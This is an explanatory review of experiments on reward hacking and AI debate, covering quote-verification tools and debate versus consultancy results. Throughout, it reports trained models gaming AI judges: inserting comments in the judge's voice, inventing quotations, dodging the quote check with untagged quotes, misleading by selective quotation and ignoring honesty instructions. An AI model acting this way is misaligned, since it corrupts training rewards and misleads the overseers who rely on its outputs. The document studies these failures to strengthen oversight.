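In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell whether a judge's scores rise because the answers are improving or because the model is learning the judge's weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the difference visible by deliberately building in a weakness. One AI judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if it found a particular feature. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum and tracked the first judge's score separately.

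They tried four features (certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed layout) on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model didn't learn to get the bonus, possibly because the feature was rare in that kind of answer.

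Exploiting a bonus sometimes lowered benchmark scores sharply. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. All six models that exploited a bonus scored lower on their own task's benchmark than the model trained without one, although two of the health models still scored slightly higher than the untrained model.

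The exploitation started between step 68 and step 478. It started early if the feature tended to appear in good answers at the beginning of training, and late if it tended to appear in bad ones. This is probably because ordinary training reinforces whatever good answers have in common, so a feature they share becomes more frequent even before the bonus has much effect. Six runs are too few to be certain of this pattern.

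Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could detect the problem from the training logs without seeing the separate scores. Their best agent detected it in all six runs and usually placed its start in or near the right range of steps. Simpler monitors, which checked each step in isolation, missed it in three runs.

None of the four features involved citations, so for now we can only predict what a model would do with a flawed support check. Suppose a judge tends to accept any passage on the right topic as support. Passages that do support a claim are nearly always on topic, so good answers would contain on-topic passages from the start, and a model should learn to exploit the judge's error early. This would also be harder to notice than self-praise, because each citation would look right until somebody read the passage.

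## Debate experiments that mark unverified quotations

In a debate, each debater has a reason to read the passages the other cites. To test whether this helps the judge, most experiments use a reading task in which only the debaters have the text. The judge knows only what the debaters choose to say and quote, so it matters whether the quotations are real.

### A story the judge can't read

The texts usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Debate researchers mostly use its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long. Because the events are fictional, general knowledge hardly helps the judge. The questions were also tested on readers with unlimited time and on readers who had only 45 seconds with the story. Many debate experiments use only questions that all the readers with unlimited time got right and most of the others got wrong,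 so the answers are clear to anyone who has read the story but hard to find by skimming.

Each question has four possible answers. The experimenters keep the right one and a tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the debaters' arguments, including any quotations. For comparison, many experiments also test *consultancy*, in which a single person or model argues for one assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time.

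A consultant, like Milgrom's salesman, can leave out every passage that counts against the assigned answer, but a debater has to expect the opponent to quote those passages.

### Genuine excerpts with and without arguments

In the earliest of these studies, judges could still look at the story, but they had only 90 seconds per question. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. Writers selected the excerpts by highlighting them in the story, so all of them were genuine and needed no check. Judges could click on an excerpt to see it in context.

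The team chose wrong answers that had tempted hurried readers, unhurried readers or both. On questions where the wrong answer had tempted both groups, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% when they also saw the arguments. The order was the same for the other questions. When judges saw arguments, each additional excerpt for an answer raised the rate at which they chose it by 4.2 percentage points.

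The writers had argued without seeing each other's work, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had other writers attack the existing arguments, again with excerpts. Judges now had up to five minutes per question and could abstain. When they saw all the excerpts but no arguments, they answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly, a difference that was not statistically significant.

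Both studies found that persuasive prose adds nothing to genuine evidence from both sides. They can't show whether an opponent protects the judge from a one-sided advocate, because no judge saw evidence from only one side.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran that comparison with the story completely hidden from the judge. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The platform highlighted these quotations in yellow to show the judge that they were word for word. Consultants had twice as much space. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each additional round.

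Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. However, the team added consultancy several months into the project, and the group of participants changed over time, so the two conditions differed in more than the protocol.

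Judges did better in debates than in consultancies, although they saw less of the story. The two debaters together quoted 362 characters of new text per round, while a consultant quoted 402. Over a session, judges saw 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote more because the judge has no other reason to believe the consultant's claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it. Irving and colleagues relied on the same effect in their one-pixel game about the cat and the dog.

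Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, even though every highlighted quotation was genuine. The team found that the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 mistakes. The experiment also had no condition without certified quotations, so it can't show how much more often consultants would have deceived the judge by inventing evidence.

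When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one.

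### How the quote tool works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters in the same setting. Language models sometimes misquote, so the team built a quote tool that works in five steps:

1. The debater puts each quotation between tags, which are short markers that a program can find.
2. When the argument is finished, the program removes the punctuation from the quotation and from the story, and changes both to lower case.
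3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it replaces the tags with tags for a verified quotation. If it doesn't, it inserts tags for an unverified one.
5. The judge reads the labelled argument, as do both debaters in the next round.

Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. AI judges received an explanation of the tags and instructions not to trust anything unverified. The program doesn't process quotations without tags, but under the instructions, text in ordinary quotation marks also counted as unverified.

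The table shows what would happen if the hidden text were the Harwick transport report, which contains the words "passenger numbers rose by 30 per cent in the line's first year".

| What the debater writes | Tagged? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Passenger numbers rose by 30 per cent in the line's first year" | Yes | Verified, because the capital letter doesn't matter |
| "passenger numbers rose by 40 per cent in the line's first year" (miscopied) | Yes | Unverified |
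| "most passengers had previously driven to work" (invented) | Yes | Unverified |
| "passenger numbers rose by 30 per cent in the line's first year" | No | Not checked, and the judge should treat it as unverified |

The tool is stricter about cuts within a quotation than GopherCite's constrained sampling. If a debater joins two distant passages with dots, the tool removes the dots and then can't find the joined words in the text. The debater can still tag the two passages separately and have both verified.

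The first row is the selective quotation from the Harwick example. It passes verification, but in a debate the opponent can quote the correction and have that verified too.

The instructions also listed deductions for unverified quotations among the judging criteria and told each debater to point out when the opponent offered no direct quotations. Debaters could earn points by showing that an opponent's quotation was misleading.

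### Accuracy with and without an opponent

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultants for three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument, and consultants up to 300. To make the arguments more persuasive, the team used best-of-n sampling, as WebGPT and GopherCite had done. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a stand-in for the judge, another model without access to the story, picked the most convincing one. The quote tool labelled the quotations before this choice, so a misquotation could keep a version from being picked.

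| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

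The advantage of debate must come from the opponent rather than the quotation check, because consultants used the quote tool too. AI judges who heard only one advocate with verified quotations did little better than guessing. Consultancy did help human judges, but a consultant with the wrong answer often misled them, mostly by withholding the key passages.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were by using different models and different numbers of candidate arguments. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Optimizing a consultant helped it more when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. The team attributes this to ordinary training, which had already made the models good at defending true answers and so left more room for improvement in defending false ones.

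This result bears on whether checking quotations leads to truer answers, because both protocols used the same check and the pressure to persuade improved verdicts only where an opponent could respond. However, picking the best of several arguments applies weaker pressure than training, which can teach a debater new tactics.

The choice of dataset probably matters as well. The models tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes a judge's job too easy. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because its long stories contain many passages that can make a wrong answer look right, so models concede less often. Every debater can therefore quote selectively, which makes this setting a reasonable test of whether an opponent can counter selective quotation.

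### Removing the quotations or the arguments

To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of debate and consultancy with an AI judge. The experts could use quotations and arguments as usual, arguments alone, or quotations alone. In both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone.

Without quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer can invent a different version of the text, and a judge who hasn't read the original can't tell. Khan and colleagues expect debate to be useful only where debaters can show the judge some kind of verified evidence.

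Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, as Parrish and colleagues also found with human judges, although the difference in their study was small. Arguments seem to help the advocate of the wrong answer more than the advocate of the right one. The main experiments still included them because people find them more natural to read and because they are closer to how people use language models. Questions about a short story may also be unusually easy to settle with quotations alone. Someone who read only the Harwick report's sentence about a "corrected count" might need an explanation of why it matters.

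This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because removing the quotations removes the evidence as well as the labels. To isolate that effect, an experiment would have to let debaters quote as before but hide from the judge which quotations had passed the check.

### How judges used the labels

Another test by the same team came closer to this. They took finished debates on 150 questions and relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified, without changing the words. With the original instructions, the AI judge was about equally accurate whichever debater's quotations they relabelled, so it was effectively ignoring the labels. The team then wrote stricter instructions that explained the labels in more detail and reminded the judge of them when it reasoned about its verdict. With these instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified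 and low when the right side's were.

Labels can therefore change verdicts, but only if the judge's instructions strongly emphasize them. Accuracy was low in the second case even though only the label had changed, so a debater with the right answer who miscopies a word in each quotation could lose a debate they should have won on the evidence.

AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even with clear instructions. Khan and colleagues list this among the judges' biases, along with overconfidence and a preference for longer arguments and for answers in a particular position. When the team surveyed its human judges, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. The survey didn't establish whether they paid attention to the colours, and the relabelling test involved only AI judges.

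More persuasive debaters used more verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, had a notably low share of unverified quotations, and choosing among several candidate arguments increased the number of verified ones for every model. Stronger debaters also quoted longer passages, while weaker ones more often repeated themselves or invented quotations. The team thinks accurate quoting is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo won more debates. But better models also argue better in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much the quotations contributed.

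### Tasks with and without a hidden text

Outside reading comprehension, the judge often has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared this setting with one where the judge also has less information, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks, including QuALITY, had an article that only the debaters could read, and a tool checked whether the passages they quoted were in it. The other six had no article to check quotations against and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and it and three weaker models judged.

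Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in all the tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser. They therefore also compared debate with judges who answered the question themselves.

On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it could read the article. On the text-only tasks with no article, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Khan and colleagues had also found little benefit without a hidden text. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, debate beat the simpler methods on only one, TruthfulQA.

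In the tasks with hidden articles, the debaters gave the judge information it couldn't get any other way, and that alone could explain the better results. The quotation check may also have helped, but separating the two effects would require an experiment that hid the article and left out the check.

Kenton and colleagues also analyzed only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the model would have given itself, since a real adviser usually argues for the answer it believes. On the tasks with an article, this answer was right 88% of the time, and judges who heard only the consultant were more accurate overall than judges of the corresponding debates. But when the stronger model was wrong, judges of debates rejected its answer much more often than judges of consultancies, who tended to accept it. Training a model on verdicts from consultancy would therefore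 risk rewarding it for its mistakes.

### Contested claims and mistaken beliefs

Judges of QuALITY debates start with no opinion, but people usually already have opinions on public health questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Each judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a three-round session with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

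The debaters and consultants received relevant sources and instructions to cite them properly. But in describing the two protocols, the team mentions no program that compared the arguments with the sources, and no labels for the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
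| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

After the sessions, the gap between debate and consultancy was statistically significant overall (10 points) and for people with mainstream views, but not for people with sceptical views (4.7 points). In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer met a single consultant who had sources and argued for the wrong answer. These judges kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. The study's design does not distinguish between consultants misquoting their sources and using them selectively.

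In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The design ensured that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debaters had no source text and argued from what they had learned in training. The description of the protocol mentions no check on any sources or quotations they might use.

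Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not significantly change their accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Results for AI judges were mixed. In the version where the team gave them no prior belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

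Debate can therefore help human judges even when nobody checks the evidence. The 57.6% accuracy in the COVID-19 debates is far below the 88% that human judges reached with Khan and colleagues' quote tool, but the gap can't be attributed to unchecked citations, because the studies also differ in their questions, judges and debaters, and in whether the judges began with mistaken beliefs. A fair comparison would give the same debaters the same sources on the same claims and check the quotations for only half of the judges.

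## Experiments that train debaters to win with quotations

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by choosing among several finished arguments, without changing the models. A model trained with the judge's verdict as its reward can learn to do whatever sways the judge. Two teams have trained debaters this way on QuALITY stories, using a quote tool that labels the quotations. A third team trained models to criticise mathematical solutions and describes no check on quotations.

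### How a label can affect the reward

GopherCite lost a fixed 2 points whenever its quotation didn't match the source. Neither of the two teams that used a quote tool included such a penalty. An unverified quotation hurts their debaters only if the label makes the judge less confident in the answer the quotation supports.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes the simplest version of such a reward. The judge, a language model, reads both arguments and computes a number called a logit for each answer. The debater who argues for answer A receives

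reward for A = logit of A − logit of B

and the debater who argues for B receives the same number with the opposite sign. If the judge can choose only A or B, this difference is the judge's log-odds. A passage that shifts the log-odds by +1 therefore adds 1 to the reward.

Suppose a debater can either quote a genuine passage with a weight of +1 or invent one that would have a weight of +3 if the judge believed it. If the judge gives unverified quotations a tenth of their weight, the invented passage earns 0.3 and training favours the genuine one. If the judge gives them half their weight, the invented passage earns 1.5 and training favours inventing. This risk is realistic because Khan and colleagues' AI judge effectively ignored the verification labels until the team rewrote its instructions.

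### Training the judge alongside the debaters

Radhakrishnan's models all started from versions of Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the opponent's, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with each other. The quote tool and the judge's instructions were much like those of Khan and colleagues.

The judge was also trained, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, even with the same training. Reading the arguments therefore raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points at the start and almost 11 at the end.

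This improvement came from training the judge, since each figure is an average over debaters of different strengths. Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but Radhakrishnan saw no strong relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which of them had the right answer, although this affected the trained judge less than the untrained one.

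The debaters could quote as much of the story as they liked. Radhakrishnan would have penalised them if they had started quoting more and more of it, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant, possibly because a debater who copied the whole story would also show the judge the passages that favour the opponent.

Radhakrishnan also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them. The trained debaters seemed to get better at finding the best evidence for their assigned answer. This skill also helps a debater assigned the wrong answer, which may be why stronger debaters didn't make the judge more accurate.

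### Learning from pairs of speeches

A year later, a team at New York University trained debaters and found that the judge did become more accurate as they improved. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 as the debater and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debater first learned to imitate about 2,600 speeches from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The team also trained the judge on human verdicts from those experiments, because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

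Each debate has two turns. Both debaters write an opening speech at the same time, then each writes a second speech after reading the other's opening. To produce training data, one debater writes two alternative speeches at every turn, so each question leads to four debates. The judge reads each debate and gives its confidence in that debater's answer. A speech's score, C, is the average confidence over the debates that contain it.

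The team then trained the model with a variant of direct preference optimization, the method that Quote-Tuning used. The standard method records only which of two texts is better. This variant also uses the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer speech 1 to speech 2:

P(speech 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

Suppose the debates that follow one opening speech end with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and those that follow the alternative end with 0.5 and 0.3. The openings score the averages, 0.7 and 0.4, so the target is an 89% preference for the higher-scoring one. For the two second speeches that scored 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 80%. These calculations don't use the correct answer to the question.

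### More quoting with an opponent, less without one

After training, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only learned by imitation. On 433 new questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the imitation-only version did. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

The team trained consultants in almost the same way, after which they convinced the judge in about half of cases, up from 36%. The training did not detectably change the judge's accuracy.

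After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-only version. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations, but its quoting varied so much that this trend is barely significant. The consultant also repeated itself more, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech came from its first, despite instructions to present new material.

The same judge saw labelled quotations from both debaters and consultants, so the labels alone didn't teach models to quote more. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that models learn to quote more when they have an opponent, because a claim without evidence looks weak beside a speech full of quotations.

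The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in training. When the team repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o, which had not been used in training, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

To find out why debate helped, the team compared it with three forms of consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over versions of the models from different stages of training.

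| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who argues for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate transcripts whose scores the team averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in the same transcript | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters, each of whom has read the other's opening speech | 77% |

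In single consultancy, the judge had instructions to "reason from absence" by deciding against the consultant if a consultant with the right answer would have had stronger arguments. Milgrom's sceptical buyer reasons in the same way, but the judge still did worse than when it could read both sides.

Most of the advantage of debate came from letting the judge hear both sides, since double consultancy also does this and came within 2 points of debate. The debaters' replies to each other added little, since judges were just as accurate in a separate experiment with one-turn debates, which allowed no replies.

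However, having an opponent did affect what the models learned. One-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy look identical to the judge, but in the second half of training the judge was more accurate with models trained for debate. So the opponent helped by supplying evidence for the other answer and by changing what training rewarded. There is little sign that it helped by explaining why a quotation was misleading, though an 8-billion-parameter model may not be good at this.

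### What the trained models quoted

Arnesen and colleagues published transcripts for two debate questions and two consultancy questions, all picked at random. These are too few to show how common any habit is, but they show that more quoted words don't always mean more evidence.

One debate was about whether a man in a story wants to ask his girlfriend Linda to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The trained debater that argued for "forever" quoted 72 words about the man kicking the door of a broken lift as proof of his commitment to marriage. The tool verified this passage, which made up more than half of the words the debater quoted in its opening speech.

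The same debater quoted the man as saying that he "loved her in more than a Non-P way", where Non-P is the story's term for a temporary marriage without children. In the full sentence, he adds that he wouldn't have admitted this even to Linda, which makes it unlikely that he was about to ask her for a permanent marriage. The imitation-only version of the model had quoted the whole sentence. Both quotations passed the check, but the shorter one is more misleading. The cut may have been accidental, because the trained model started another quotation in the middle of Linda's name.

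The opponent didn't restore the missing words, but it did quote another useful passage, in which the man is certain that Linda would never agree to any other kind of marriage. It also told the judge twice that a quotation from the other debater wasn't in the text, although the tool had verified it. Labels are useful here because they let a judge who can't read the story see that the accusation is false.

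The other debate was about how many times Mrs. Perkins runs into an actress called Darling Toujours. One trained debater quoted a sentence in which Darling and a man named Carlton sit down "across from her", meaning across from Mrs. Perkins. The opponent quoted the same sentence and argued that it described a meeting between Darling and Carlton. Both quotations were genuine, so the labels couldn't help the judge work out who "her" was.

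The trained consultants found other ways around the check. One put its quotations in ordinary quotation marks and numbered them "Quote 1" and "Quote 2", so the tool never tested them. If the team counted only tagged quotations, the untagged ones would explain part of the 70% drop.

Another consultant had to show that an official called the dilettante was jealous. As evidence, it quoted him as saying "You've had your eye on her for some time". A longer quotation in the same speech shows that somebody else said this to him. The tool had verified both quotations, because it checks whether the words are in the story but not who speaks them.

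### Critics who exploit the judge

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters without a hidden text in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy on nine tasks.

In the new experiment, a solver answers a competition-style mathematics question and a critic responds to the solution. The judge then decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver and the critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge is a smaller Gemini model that doesn't learn during training. It votes eight times. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure what was happening.

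Without a critic, the solver soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

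The team considers the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long text. The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. Kenton and colleagues think that critics trained in debate will probably hack the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge that the limit also stops critics from properly explaining subtle errors.

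The critic also learned to ignore its instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It behaved the same way when instructed to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Some of its critiques pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, which convinced the judge. Others quibbled over the wording of the question, but these seldom won a majority of the votes.

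### Invented quotations and a weakened judge

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its visible response under fifty words. When the debate consisted only of a solution and a critique, the critic mostly bluffed. It routinely invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge.

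The paper describes no program for checking quotations in any of these runs. The only rule about sources, in the judge's instructions, was to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, since the solver might cite results that don't exist. The judge could read both the question and the solution, so it could have compared the critic's quotations with the originals. A string search would have caught any invented quotation attributed to either text with very little compute.

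The team then let the solver reply to the critique. The critic behaved much as before, but the judge started to pay attention to the mathematics again. The solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Like the critic, the solver turned to capital letters and accusations in its replies.

A further experiment suggests why a critic might learn to bluff. The team trained critics on the known answers while keeping the solutions fixed. Critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was their only task, but they improved slowly when they had to convince the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. If true arguments often fail to persuade a judge, a critic has more incentive to try false ones.

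Kenton and colleagues report a less encouraging result from Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's team used easier questions, most of which their model could already answer. They think this is why Wells's team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Neither team has shown that the choice of questions explains the different results.

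### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines which conditions predict whether a critic will help. The researchers didn't train any debaters. They tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the task and the proposed solution, and the critic was free to agree with the solution.

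The team measured how well the judge told correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an average of the F1 scores for the two groups. When the judge heard a critic as well as the solver, this average rose by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and did not change significantly in the other two. In those three pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting incorrect solutions is particularly harmful in training because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

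In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objections as if they were testimony. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis because five pairs are so few.

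They also found that letting the solver and the critic respond to each other made no measurable difference, as Arnesen and colleagues had found with one-turn debates. A reply did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but the critic there had been trained to win and bluffed most of the time. Replies may help more when there are more bluffs to expose.

A quote label saves the judge a small part of the checking, so it might help most when the judge wouldn't check for itself. None of these teams tested this by training the same debaters with and without labels. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had labels and learned to quote more, while the mathematics critics had none and learned to invent quotations when the judge was weak. But the two experiments also used different tasks, models and judges, and only the mathematics judge could read the text in dispute. The mathematics critics who faced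 the normal judge had no labels either, and Kenton and colleagues don't list invented quotations among those critics' tactics.

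## Experiments and transcript analyses on selective quotation

If a check catches a debater's invented quotations, the debater might quote selectively instead, or might argue more honestly. To find out which happens, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the check and count the invented and selective quotations in each case. Nobody seems to have run this comparison with models that argue for a conclusion. But several experiments show how far true evidence alone can mislead, and others show what models learn when training rewards approval and nobody checks the evidence.

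### Agents that could only pick true sentences

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) gave each agent one possible answer to a reading-comprehension question, right or wrong. The agent picked the sentence from the passage that would best convince a judge of that answer. Agents couldn't invent evidence because they couldn't write anything. The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students, RACE (four options per question) and DREAM (three options, with dialogues as passages). Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible.

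The judge was a question-answering model. Some agents tested every sentence on it and kept the most effective one, while others learned to predict a sentence's effect without querying the judge. For 100 questions from each collection, the team then showed people the question, the options and the one sentence an agent had picked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people chose the agent's answer. For each collection, the table uses the agent that was best at defending wrong answers.

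| What people saw | RACE, agent's answer right | RACE, agent's answer wrong | DREAM, agent's answer right | DREAM, agent's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| Sentence picked by a person | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Sentence picked by the agent | 74.6 | 31.1 | 79.4 | 38.7 |

On RACE, quoting one real sentence from the passage nearly doubled the rate at which people chose a given wrong answer. Agents arguing for the right answer raised the rate at which people chose it by more, 22 points on RACE and 36 on DREAM, so requiring real quotations favoured the truth but did not prevent agents from misleading people. On RACE, humans who selected the quotations misled readers about as well as the agents did, which suggests that the passages themselves contain sentences that can mislead people.

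Model judges were easy to sway too. On RACE, they chose an agent's answer 25% of the time without any evidence and more than 46% of the time after seeing a sentence picked by the best learned agents, even if the agent had trained on a different judge. The 46% figure combines right and wrong answers. In one DREAM example, two people talk about life in fifty years, and the question is what they are discussing. Three agents each picked a different line of the conversation, and each line made the judge more than 99% confident in a different answer.

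On RACE, the agents that tested sentences on the judge convinced people slightly less often than those that had learned to predict the same judge. Perez and colleagues suspect that testing every sentence sometimes finds one that sways the judge but that a human reader wouldn't consider evidence. A model trained against an AI judge could exploit the same weakness with quotations that pass every check for exact wording.

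### Why judges reached wrong verdicts

Debaters and consultants can do more than pick sentences, so it is harder to tell how they mislead. To investigate this, Khan and colleagues examined all 161 cases, out of 953 judgements, in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates. The team read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and assigned one or more causes to each mistake. The table lists the most common causes, along with one about unverified quotations.

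| Cause | Wrong consultancy verdicts | Wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer | 74% | n/a |
| The expert with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| The debater with the right answer didn't respond adequately to the opponent | n/a | 26% |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread or overlooked evidence | 11% | 25% |
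| The story only implied the right answer | 4% | 14% |
| The judge believed a consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | n/a |
| The expert with the right answer used unverified quotations | 3% | 0% |

Because the categories overlap, the full list of causes adds up to 138% for consultancies and 183% for debates.

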